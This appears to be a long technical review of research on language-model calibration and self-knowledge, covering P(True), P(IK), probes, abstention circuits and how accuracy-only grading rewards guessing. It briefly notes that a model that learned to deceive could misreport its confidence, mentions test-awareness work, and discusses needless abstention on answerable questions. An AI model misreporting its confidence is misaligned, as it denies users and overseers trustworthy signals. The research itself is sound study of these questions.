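The list gives the model evidence about which answer it tends to produce. Semantic entropy uses similar evidence, but a separate program measures the agreement. The list clearly helped on short answers and helped less on GSM8K and HumanEval. Long solutions may be harder to compare, since two correct programs can look quite different. In a related test, the entropy of sampled answers became a worse predictor of success on HumanEval as models grew, because larger models wrote a greater variety of correct programs.

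To measure the practical benefit, Kadavath and colleagues used selective prediction, comparing the accuracy of all answers with the accuracy of those the model rated more than 50% likely to be right. These answers were right much more often, and the difference grew with model size. The researchers concluded that models' ability to check answers was improving faster than their ability to produce them.

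The Brier score is less useful for comparing model sizes on HumanEval, because small models got almost every problem wrong and could score well by giving every answer a P(True) near zero.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) measured P(True) in newer instruction-tuned models, which answered MMLU questions in paragraphs. Without solved examples, P(True) had an ECE of 0.219 and an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B, and an ECE of 0.197 and an AUROC of 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each model's graded answers. These calibrators had an ECE of 0.017 and an AUROC of 0.86 for Llama, and an ECE of 0.037 and an AUROC of 0.81 for Gemma. Untrained P(True) can still rank newer models' answers fairly well, but its values are unreliable as probabilities.

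### P(IK): predicting success from the question alone

P(True) requires a proposed answer. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer correctly, predicted before it writes anything. A system could use this prediction to decide whether to attempt a question or look for help first.

To create training labels, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and graded them. If 20 were right, the question appeared in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". For a prediction p, the loss on these 30 copies is

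loss = −20 log p − 10 log(1 − p).

The loss is lowest where 20/p = 10/(1 − p), which gives p = 2/3. The repeated labels therefore train the model to predict 0.67, the share of its answers that were right.

That share is an imperfect measure of knowledge. Suppose 40% of a model's answers name the right person and the other 60% are split among a dozen other people. The right answer is the most common one, but the target for P(IK) is only 0.4. The target can also be too high. Owain Evans gave Kadavath and colleagues the example of naming a composite integer between 1 and 100, which a model picking integers at random would get right about three quarters of the time.

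The predictor was a classification head, a small added output layer that converts the network's internal state at the last token into a probability. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model together with this head. They also tried training the model to write a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

They trained one version on TriviaQA alone and another on TriviaQA, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python problems from GitHub. The table shows results for the 52-billion-parameter model. AUROC here measures how well P(IK) separates questions that the model gets right in more than half of its samples from the rest.

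| Test | AUROC: trained on TriviaQA | AUROC: trained on four tasks | Brier score: trained on TriviaQA | Brier score: trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python problems | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On new TriviaQA questions, P(IK) ranked questions well and was very well calibrated. Training on trivia carried over unevenly to other tasks. On LAMBADA, P(IK) was low for nearly every question, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

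The score of 0.928 for transfer to arithmetic may partly reflect the test's wide range of difficulty, from one-digit additions to problems such as 622 × 363 − 596. A model could rank many of these correctly just by giving lower probabilities to problems with longer numbers. Lin and colleagues had tested a similar explanation for GPT-3's stated confidence.

Most of the gains from training on four tasks are unsurprising, because the model had trained on the same kinds of question as the test. GSM8K is the exception, since neither version trained on it. AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.624 to 0.752, so more varied training improved the ranking of unfamiliar questions. Calibration improved too, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The Brier score is less informative here, because the model got most of these problems wrong and low predictions usually scored well.

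P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained useful information, although the model had been trained on questions alone. For "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", it rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Across TriviaQA, adding a relevant article raised average P(IK), and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

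An experiment with hints for GSM8K problems makes it less likely that P(IK) rose simply because the prompt contained more text. Hints that led to the right answer raised P(IK), and longer portions of a good hint generally raised it further. Hints that led to a wrong answer also raised it, but by less, and hints for a different problem lowered it. An article on the right subject that omits the answer, like the passages for unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, would be a harder test.

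### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

Some questions are hard for nearly every model, so a predictor could do well by learning which questions are difficult in general, without any information about the particular model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models, A and B, which had the same design and 12 billion parameters each but were trained on different collections of text.

The models usually succeeded and failed on the same TriviaQA questions, so the researchers looked at those that only one model got right. A alone answered 650 correctly, and B alone answered 826. The table gives each model's average P(IK).

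| Questions | Average from A | Average from B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is right | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B is right | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave the higher average P(IK) to the questions that it got right itself, by 5.5 percentage points for A and 6.8 for B. If P(IK) had reflected only a level of difficulty shared by both models, both should have given the higher average to the same group. P(IK) therefore contained some information about the particular model, though not much.

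This information could have come from the graded answers used in training rather than from access to the model's own internal state. Model A's graded answers could have taught it that it is good at geography and bad at film, and another model could learn the same from them. Kadavath and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which they trained one copy of each model to predict A's success and another copy to predict B's.

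| Starting model | Predicting A: AUROC | Predicting A: Brier score | Predicting B: AUROC | Predicting B: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8633 | 0.1491 | 0.8460 | 0.1582 |
| B | 0.8631 | 0.1497 | 0.8717 | 0.1443 |

Model B predicted its own success better than model A predicted B's, with an AUROC of 0.872 compared with 0.846, but A predicted its own success no better than B did. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar pattern on the questions where the two models differed, and they call the results mixed but encouraging.

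These four AUROCs could mean that B has special information about itself and A does not. Alternatively, both models could have an advantage of about 0.013 when predicting themselves, while B is also about 0.013 better than A at predicting either model. The two effects would then cancel for predictions of A and add up for predictions of B. Results from one pair of models are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

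### Do models predict their own errors better than other models do?

Xiao and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison with Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU. When the predictor received both the question and the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. When the predictor received only the question, as with P(IK), the two were about equally good. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

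Those two accuracies are weak evidence. Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so a predictor that always expected success would be about as accurate. Xiao and colleagues found stronger evidence by training Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models. It predicted Llama 3.1 8B's errors with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.86 for a predictor trained only on Llama's answers. For Gemma 3 27B, the AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.87. The predictor trained on eight models had more data, but the extra data could help only if the other models' mistakes resemble the target model's.

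Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether such shared mistakes hide a model's information about itself. For each target model, they trained linear probes to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. They compared a probe trained on the target's own internal states after it had processed the question with probes trained on other models' internal states.

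The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. On the full test sets, a model's own states gave no reliable advantage over another model's states. But two models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a probe on another model could do well by detecting whether that other model would succeed.

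Like Kadavath and colleagues, Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Each model's own states now gave a small but statistically significant advantage on factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but none on mathematics problems. The factual advantage was near zero in the network's early layers and grew in later ones. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that it reflects whether the model has retrieved a fact, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem itself.

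The advantage is too small to have much practical use. In a version of the test that also included the larger Qwen3-32B, Gemma's own states improved AUROC on TriviaQA by 0.034, averaged over layers. The reported figures imply a rise from about 0.50 to 0.53 on these selected questions, so even the probe on Gemma's own states was barely better than chance. Part of the difference may come from how the questions were selected. If a probe on another model has learned to detect that model's success, it will make wrong predictions on questions where the two models have opposite results. Such an effect would still indicate model-specific information, but it makes the size of the advantage hard to interpret.

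Other studies ask whether models can predict their own behavior in general, which is a broader question than whether they can predict their errors. Three of them found little or no special access:

- *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models' answers about their own behavior described other models almost as well, with scores of 0.27 for themselves and 0.25 for others.
- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other, and neither had an advantage in predicting itself.
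- *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage, and success depended at least as much on the general ability of the model giving the explanation.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, finding that a model's explanations of its own behavior were more useful for predicting that behavior than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. Some of the models could draw on their own reasoning text, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which do not produce any. The results may therefore depend on the type of test, and a model could have useful information about its reasons without being especially good at predicting its errors.

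### Inside the choice to answer or abstain

A model may contain information about its chance of success without using it to decide whether to answer. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, have begun to examine that decision directly.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0 and two other sets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Before a model wrote its first token, they compared the highest score for any token that could begin an abstention, such as "I don't know", with the highest score for any other token. In 97.6% of cases, the model abstained if the first score was higher and answered if the second was higher.

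The difference in scores separated the two kinds of question with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favored answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues searched for the parts of each network that most influenced the decision. They gave every part an adjustable gate and trained all the gates together, first with pressure to open and then with pressure to close. They counted a part as important if its gate resisted the pressure, as about 5% typically did.

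The parts of the model that favored answering were mostly in earlier layers, and those that favored abstaining came later. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the later signals to abstain are often too weak to overturn the tendency to answer. Strengthening the parts that favored answering almost eliminated needless abstention. Strengthening the parts that favored abstaining reduced unsupported answers, but some remained even when the output of those parts was multiplied by 1,000.

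However, removing the parts that supposedly favored answering made models answer more often. The difference in scores also became much less useful for telling answerable from unanswerable questions. These parts therefore seem to carry information about whether a question has an answer and also make the model more likely to respond.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small network on the outputs of the important parts of the model. Compared with the model's own decision, the network improved accuracy by 12.2 percentage points and reduced needless abstentions from 32% to 12.7% of answerable questions. Some of the accuracy gain may come from a better threshold, but AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, also rose from 0.78 to 0.86. The network resembles the trained calibrators of earlier question answering, though it predicts whether a question is answerable. The study does not cover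 wrong answers to answerable questions, which P(IK) addressed.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared abstention on ambiguous questions, questions beyond the model's knowledge and harmful requests. For each type, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the feature that should cause abstention. They averaged the differences in Qwen3-4B's internal state between the paired prompts to get a direction. Adding this direction to the model's internal state could make it abstain more often, and subtracting it could make it abstain less. A direction computed from one type also affected abstention on the other types, so the three seem to share part of their mechanism. However, the questions beyond the model's knowledge were about invented people and works, so nobody could have answered them.

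Real but unfamiliar subjects are closer to what P(IK) measures. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) examined two features that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B, one for familiar entities and one for unfamiliar ones. An entity, such as a film or a basketball player, counted as unfamiliar if the model got every tested fact about it wrong.

Pushing the "unfamiliar" feature far above its normal range raised abstention on questions about unfamiliar entities from 33% to 79%. Setting it near the top of its normal range changed abstention by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. So a feature can have a strong effect when pushed this far but do little in ordinary use. Che and Li also tested broader directions that separate familiar from unfamiliar entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value for an unfamiliar entity into a question about a familiar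 one reproduced 89% of the normal difference in abstention between the two. Copying the value for a familiar entity into a question about an unfamiliar one removed only 7% of that difference, perhaps because other parts of the network compensated.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* studies abstention on factual questions with four options, one of which is always correct. Models first answered 1,000 questions without being able to abstain, which gave a measure of their confidence. They then received the same questions with an option to abstain and a warning that some might have no correct answer. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, even after controlling for difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o answered each question correctly over 20 runs. A model's written confidence helped predict its abstentions even when its token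 probabilities were already taken into account, although it was worse than they were at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then altered the internal state of Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained less when they moved its state towards the pattern found on high-confidence questions, and more when they moved it the other way. They had defined high confidence by how far the best answer's probability exceeded that of abstaining, so the pattern may partly represent the decision whether to abstain. The findings also apply only to models that use the option to abstain. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

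## What the 2022 studies kept from question answering and what they left out

Both 2022 alignment studies took up problems that question-answering researchers had already worked on, but neither adopted all of the earlier methods. Their reference lists show which of this work they acknowledged, and the lessons they applied from it can be seen in their experiments.

### The citation record

Lin and colleagues treat abstention as a closely related problem and describe the calibrator of Kamath and colleagues. They also describe how Jiang and colleagues added up the probabilities of an answer's paraphrases, but object that this method takes extra computation and fails when a question has too many right answers to list.

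Kadavath and colleagues discuss this earlier work in a few sentences. They cite Jiang and colleagues and Desai and Durrett, and comment that earlier models had usually needed correction to become well calibrated. They give selective prediction one sentence and cite only Varshney and colleagues for it. They describe the chatbot study by Mielke and colleagues as perhaps the most similar to their own, and call the study of GPT-3's stated confidence "quite similar".

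| Does the paper cite this work? | Lin and colleagues | Kadavath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, on temperature scaling | Yes | Yes |
| Desai and Durrett | Yes | Yes |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes, at length | Yes |
| Kamath and colleagues | Yes, at length | No |
| Varshney and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Mielke and colleagues | No | Yes, as perhaps the most similar |
| Rajpurkar and colleagues, on SQuAD 2.0 | No | No |
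| Chow; El-Yaniv and Wiener; Geifman and El-Yaniv | No | No |

The researchers may have known of work they did not cite. The Anthropic group cites two papers that describe or test calibrators of the kind Kamath and colleagues used, so it could have learned of the idea from those papers. The two alignment groups were also in contact. Owain Evans and Jacob Hilton commented on a draft of the Anthropic paper, and both papers' acknowledgments include Paul Christiano, Dan Hendrycks and Daniel Ziegler.

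Lin and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously shown a model expressing calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language. Mielke and colleagues had trained BlenderBot to express doubt two years earlier. The claim is still defensible, because a separate calibrator decided how confident BlenderBot's replies should sound, whereas GPT-3 wrote its own confidence level. But Lin and colleagues do not discuss the earlier system, so their readers could not make that comparison.

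### Influence and resemblance

The papers show direct influence in only a few places. Lin and colleagues took their calibration error, with equally filled bins, from a 2015 paper by Nguyen and O'Connor on natural language processing. Their Multi-answer test covers the case that they thought Jiang and colleagues could not handle. The lettered options that worked so well for Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic came from a different source, the work on DeepMind's language model Gopher. Gopher's developers had found promising calibration on MMLU with that format, and Kadavath and colleagues write that this result led them to try various formats.

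P(IK) closely resembles a trained calibrator. In both cases, a developer grades a model's answers and trains a predictor on the grades. But the paper does not trace P(IK) to the calibrators of question answering. The idea may have come from reinforcement learning instead, though the paper does not say so. It calls the added output layer a "value head", which in reinforcement learning predicts how much reward a model will earn. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is the probability of being right, which is what P(IK) estimates.

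P(True) resembles the answer validators in older question-answering pipelines, since both judge an answer that another step proposed. Here too, the paper cites no validator. It compares the version of P(True) that uses several sampled answers with self-consistency, a method that samples many chains of reasoning and picks the most common result.

A 2002 validator that Kamath and colleagues cite relied on the redundancy of the web, where many pages state the same fact. P(True) with five samples also relies on repetition, but all the samples come from one model. If that model has learned a falsehood, its samples may all repeat it, whereas an outside source might contradict it.

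### Unfamiliar questions and mixed tests

Both studies kept testing on unfamiliar questions and gave it a larger role. Kadavath and colleagues wanted to study how honesty generalizes because they worried about how AI systems will behave in unfamiliar situations or when they know something that people do not. Lin and colleagues made the test harder than usual by training on only one group of tasks. They note that other methods often need examples from the new domain or from several training domains.

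The question-answering model that Kamath and colleagues used did worse on unfamiliar questions and was overconfident about them. GPT-3 instead did better on the Multi-answer questions than on its training questions, and was underconfident. In both cases, confidence stayed too close to the level that suited the training questions. A developer who expects a model to be overconfident on everything unfamiliar would therefore adjust its confidence in the wrong direction when the new questions are easier.

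Neither study, however, tested a single threshold on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions. MaxProb had done clearly worse than the trained calibrator on such mixtures. The two had done about equally well when the questions were all of one kind, so scores for separate test sets cannot show this gap.

The 2022 methods would probably have had trouble with mixtures too. If GPT-3 states too little confidence in its answers to Multi-answer questions, a threshold that suits addition will withhold many of the right ones. Similarly, P(IK) trained only on trivia is low for nearly every LAMBADA question, so a single threshold for a mixture of the two could discard almost all the LAMBADA answers, right and wrong alike. The AUROC of 0.606 for LAMBADA does not reflect this, because it compares LAMBADA questions only with one another.

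Kadavath and colleagues pooled five tasks, weighted equally, in one chart of P(True). But the prompt for each question included 20 examples from the same task, so none of the questions were unfamiliar in the earlier sense.

### Baselines and the control for self-knowledge

Question-answering researchers had learned to compare every new confidence score with MaxProb, which requires no extra computation and is hard to beat. Lin and colleagues kept this practice, comparing verbalized probability with the answer's own probability and with a constant guess. The constant guess did about as well as verbalized probability on Multiply-divide.

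Kadavath and colleagues tested simple signals too, but in an appendix:

- They averaged the log probability per token of the model's most likely answer. They decided against adding up the log probabilities, because harder programming problems need longer answers and the total would partly measure length.
- They estimated the entropy of the model's answers from 200 samples per question.
- They put 30 sampled answers into one prompt and measured how well the model predicted the text. Repeated answers are easier to predict than varied ones.

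All three signals partly separated questions the model could answer from those it could not, but the charts for them do not include P(True) or P(IK). The definition of an answerable question also differs for HumanEval. In the appendix, a problem counts as answerable if the model had a better than even chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, while the main text uses the model's success rate on single attempts. The paper therefore does not establish how much self-evaluation adds to the probabilities the model already provides. The comparison is worth making because, in a later study of Gemma 3 27B, average token probability predicted errors slightly better than the model's stated confidence did.

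A claim about self-knowledge needs another control, an outside model that predicts the same errors. If the outside model predicts them equally well, a model's good predictions about itself are no evidence that it has special access to its own knowledge. Mielke and colleagues included such a control, the BERT model that predicted BlenderBot's errors from the words alone. Lin and colleagues used a weaker version, the regression on digits, operators and number formats, which tests for a few rules of thumb but not for everything an outside model could learn from GPT-3's graded answers.

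Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that P(IK) might reflect how hard a question is in general. They tested this directly with models A and B, and improved on the earlier control in one respect by using an outside predictor as large as the model it predicted. They tested one pair of models on one dataset.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" does not include a matched comparison for P(True), but it does test how well models of different sizes judge one another's answers. Larger models were better judges of answers from models of every size, so a larger model judged a small model's answers better than the small model did. General ability seems to have mattered more than whether the model was judging itself, which fits the paper's description of P(True) as an estimate of an external fact.

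### Unanswerable questions and grading errors

The 2022 studies concern questions that a particular model would get wrong, not questions that have no right answer. Every question in CalibratedMath has at least one right answer, and the Anthropic researchers set out to test questions without one only in their "none of the above" experiment.

This restriction was reasonable, but it limits the uses of P(IK). A question with a false premise would have a training target of zero, and so would an obscure question that the model always gets wrong. A low P(IK) is a reason to abstain in both cases, but it doesn't show whether the user needs the premise corrected or needs a search engine to find the answer. Later tests such as AbstentionBench have the opposite gap, with no category for answerable questions that the model would get wrong.

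The two studies differ most in how they dealt with grading errors. Lin and colleagues largely avoided them by choosing arithmetic, where a program can generate the questions and check the answers. The Anthropic group graded programs by running tests on them, and graded GSM8K solutions by their final number. For TriviaQA, however, it compared strings, the kind of grading that had marked many acceptable answers wrong in Kamath and colleagues' work.

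Sampling 30 answers to each question reduces the effect of luck, but if a model phrases the right answer in a way the grader rejects, it may do so in most of the samples. P(IK) is then trained to predict a low chance of success on a question the model can answer. Ten solved examples in each prompt helped keep answers in the expected format, which probably made such cases rarer. The paper does not report how many remained.

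### Coverage and the price of an error

Kamath and colleagues reported how many questions a system could answer while keeping 80% or 90% of its answers right. Neither 2022 study reports this measure or a risk-coverage curve. Lin and colleagues give only squared error and calibration error. Kadavath and colleagues come closer by comparing the accuracy of all answers with the accuracy of those with a P(True) above 50%.

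That comparison uses a single threshold of 50%, which is right if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. The comparison is also informative only if coverage is reported. Filtering that raises accuracy from 50% to 90% is impressive if the system still answers half of the questions, but much less so if it answers 2%. In the test without solved examples from the task, almost every arithmetic answer had a P(True) above 50%, so the filter would have removed almost none of them. Ranking the answers by P(True) might still have been useful with a higher threshold, and a risk-coverage curve would have shown whether it was.

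Neither study gave the model itself a choice between answering and abstaining, with a cost for each kind of mistake. The Brier score, which both use, takes the cost into account only indirectly. Under the scoring that Terven and colleagues used, where a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, a system's average score per question over all thresholds t is

(accuracy − Brier score) / 2.

Lin and colleagues kept GPT-3's answers fixed, so every method has the same accuracy, and the method with the lowest squared error also has the highest average score. On Multi-answer, verbalized percentages had a squared error of 22.0, compared with 34.1 for the constant guess. That difference corresponds to about 0.06 points per question.

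The average gives equal weight to a user who tolerates almost any error and one who tolerates almost none. The method with the best average may therefore do badly at the low error rates that matter to a pharmacist who needs 95% of answers to be right, and the older measures exist for users like this.

### What the alignment researchers wanted to know

One reply to these criticisms is that the 2022 researchers were not trying to build a product. Kamath and colleagues wanted to avoid showing users wrong answers, so they could use any signal that predicted errors, including passage length. Lin and colleagues wanted a model to communicate its own internal states. A random forest that predicts errors from passage length can help a system decide when to abstain, but it doesn't show whether the question-answering model can report what it represents.

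Kadavath and colleagues likewise treat calibration as one part of honesty, along with giving accurate information, predicting one's own behavior, revealing one's reasoning faithfully and not learning to deceive. They also raise problems that earlier question-answering research had little reason to consider. Initial training teaches a model to imitate human text, so their experiments cannot separate what is true from what people say. A model that had learned to deceive could also misreport its confidence.

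This reply justifies leaving out coverage at 80% accuracy, which is a poor measure of honesty, but not the limited use of outside predictors, because comparing a model with them is necessary to test whether it knows what *it* knows. The reply is also less convincing for the Anthropic paper's practical claim that models can usefully sort their own right answers from their wrong ones.

The change of aim brought gains. The calibrator of Kamath and colleagues used the probabilities of text spans and the length of a passage, so it did not work on computer programs or worked solutions to mathematics problems. P(True) works on both with almost the same prompt. It also needs far less labelled data. Twenty graded examples in the prompt gave reasonable calibration, whereas the calibrator trained on 3,200. Verbalized probability works even when a developer has no access to token probabilities, and a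 user can ask for it in ordinary language.

Of these methods, only P(True) clearly removed the need for a separate model in the experiments. Lin and colleagues took answers from the original GPT-3 and confidence from a fine-tuned version of it. For P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, which produced a second model as large as the first.

### Why training on text produces errors

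The 2022 studies gave evidence that language models contain usable signals about their own errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, published in 2025 by Adam Kalai and three colleagues, cited that evidence and asked why models still state falsehoods confidently. The paper attributes this to the initial training on text and to how developers grade models afterwards.

The first part compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Suppose there are E plausible false statements and a much smaller number, V, of valid ones, and that all the training text is valid. A test draws half its statements from the training distribution and half at random from the false statements. A language model can classify these statements by accepting as valid every one it gives a probability above 1/E.

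If the classifier accepts a share f of the false statements, the model must produce those statements with a total probability of more than f, since each has a probability above 1/E. Suppose the classifier also rejects valid statements that make up a share g of the training text. If the model is calibrated, about the same share of its output will fall below the threshold. Nearly all of that output must be false, because a small number of valid statements, each with a probability of at most 1/E, cannot account for much of it. The model's error rate is therefore at least about f + g, while the classifier's error rate on the balanced test is (f + g)/2. In full, the result is

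error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − V/E − δ,

where δ is the difference between the shares of the model's output and of the training text that lie above the threshold.

Kalai and his colleagues expect δ to be small after initial training. If δ were large, multiplying the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold by one factor would reduce the training loss, so training should already have made that change. Nakkiran and colleagues make a similar argument for calibration over meanings.

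No pattern connects a person with a birthday, so a model that has never encountered the right date cannot tell it from the 364 wrong ones. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how many facts are missing from the training text by counting those that appear in it exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a model with only its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

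This does not make errors inevitable for every system. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers what it can from a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Like SHRDLU, it rarely goes wrong because it stays within a narrow domain. OpenAI likewise says in its summary of the paper that models can avoid hallucinations by abstaining when they are uncertain.

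The theorem implies that a base model that never errs must be badly calibrated in the sense of δ. But δ concerns the probabilities of whole texts, so a system can still state calibrated confidence in its answers and withhold those that are probably wrong.

### How grading rewards guessing

The second part of the argument is that later training could teach models to abstain but often doesn't, because most tests give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, so a model can only gain by guessing.

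Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first abstains on the other 40. The second guesses on them and gets 4 right, so a developer who compares the models by accuracy will choose the second, which has 64% to the first's 60%. But if each correct answer earns 1 point and each error loses 1, the first scores 60 and the second 28.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. These include MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which use multiple-choice questions, and SWE-bench, where a program checks whether a software fix passes its tests. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates responses from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair response containing a falsehood. Language models also grade some of the other benchmarks, and they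 sometimes accept wrong answers that sound plausible.

In the 2022 studies, researchers asked whether models had a signal of their own errors, but the main tests gave developers no reason to make models act on it. The studies did not create this situation, since accuracy had long been the standard measure, but they show how easily researchers overlooked the consequences of an error.

Kalai and his colleagues do not think more tests for hallucination would solve the problem, because most of the tests developers compete on would still reward guessing. They want existing benchmarks to include stated confidence thresholds, with matching penalties for wrong answers. A model could then follow one policy at every threshold, answering only if its chance of being right is above that threshold.

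They call such a policy behavioral calibration. A tester can check for it by repeating the questions with different thresholds and comparing accuracy and error rates, without asking the model for a confidence level. Each threshold gives one coverage value and one risk value, so the model's own decisions to answer or abstain would trace the risk-coverage curve of selective prediction.

The threshold follows from Chow's rule, but the paper does not cite Chow, El-Yaniv, Geifman or Kamath. The paper says error penalties are well studied in hallucination research. It proposes telling the model the penalty, which it says only a few earlier studies had done, and building that penalty into tests that developers already use.

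Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again argue in the *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that both next-word prediction and accuracy tests reward unwarranted guessing. The new title puts evaluation first, the part that developers can change most easily.

The argument proves that guessing is the best policy under right-or-wrong grading, and the survey of benchmarks shows that such grading is common, but neither measures how much leaderboards influence how developers train models. The experiments by Damani and colleagues are closer to direct evidence, because a model trained with a reward of 1 or 0 stated almost complete confidence in nearly every answer. But they concern the training reward, which a developer can change even if public benchmarks stay the same.

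Kalai and his colleagues acknowledge some limits of their proposal. The ideal penalty depends on the harm an error would do in a particular use, so any threshold in a general test is somewhat arbitrary. Sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" also ignores the difference between a trivial error and a dangerous one. And a model can express doubt in other ways, such as leaving out a detail or asking a question.

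Some recent work has returned to reporting risk and coverage together. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) treats abstention as a decision and considers risk before counting lower coverage as a failure. It uses the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, partly because automatic grading of free-form answers is unreliable.

### Training that rewards abstention

Developers can also put the price of an error into the training reward. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns a and a wrong answer loses c. Answering an individual question is then better than abstaining when the probability p of being right satisfies

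p > (a + c)/(1 + c).

With no reward for abstaining, this is the same rule as for a test with penalties. With no penalty and a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, the threshold is 30%. The threshold depends on both the penalty and the reward, so increasing both may make a model much more cautious than the developer intended.

A penalty for wrong answers can also teach a model to abstain on everything. A model that gets 22% of questions right and loses a point for each error averages about −0.56 points per question, so it could greatly improve its score by never answering. The training is useful only if the model learns which questions to decline.

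Suppose this model answers every question before training, and training teaches it to decline 55% of them and answer 40% of the rest correctly. The table gives the risk and coverage for this imaginary case.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 45% |
| Risk | 78% | 60% |
| Right answers per 1,000 questions | 220 | 180 |
| Wrong answers per 1,000 questions | 780 | 270 |

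The model's accuracy rose from 22% on all questions to 40% on those it answers, but this does not mean that it knows more. Out of every 1,000 questions, it now declines 550, and it gives 40 fewer right answers and 510 fewer wrong ones. If the training did not change the answers it still gives, it would have been right on only about 7% of the questions it declines. Declining 550 questions at random would have lost about 121 right answers, so the model has some success in choosing which questions to decline.

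Whether the result is good enough depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. The trained model scores higher than the original at any penalty above about 0.08. But three in five of its answers are wrong, so at any penalty above about 0.67 it scores lower than a system that never answers. At a penalty of 1, it loses 90 points per 1,000 questions. Users who need mostly correct answers would need a much stricter threshold, and these figures do not show how accurate the model would be at one.

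They also leave open what the model learned. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) makes the general point that a change in accuracy under new incentives may reflect a change in ability or only a shift in the decision threshold. The original model's risk-coverage curve would help to settle this. A researcher could measure the original model's accuracy on the 45% of questions where its token probabilities were highest. If that accuracy were also about 40%, the training would have taught the model to use a ranking it already had. If it were much lower, the model would have learned something new about which questions it gets wrong.

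Even a shifted threshold can help chatbot users, who usually cannot see token probabilities or set a threshold themselves. But training with one fixed reward builds in the same penalty for errors for every user, whether they are playing a trivia game or checking a drug dose. Stating the threshold in the prompt would let the penalty vary, if the model has learned to adjust to it.
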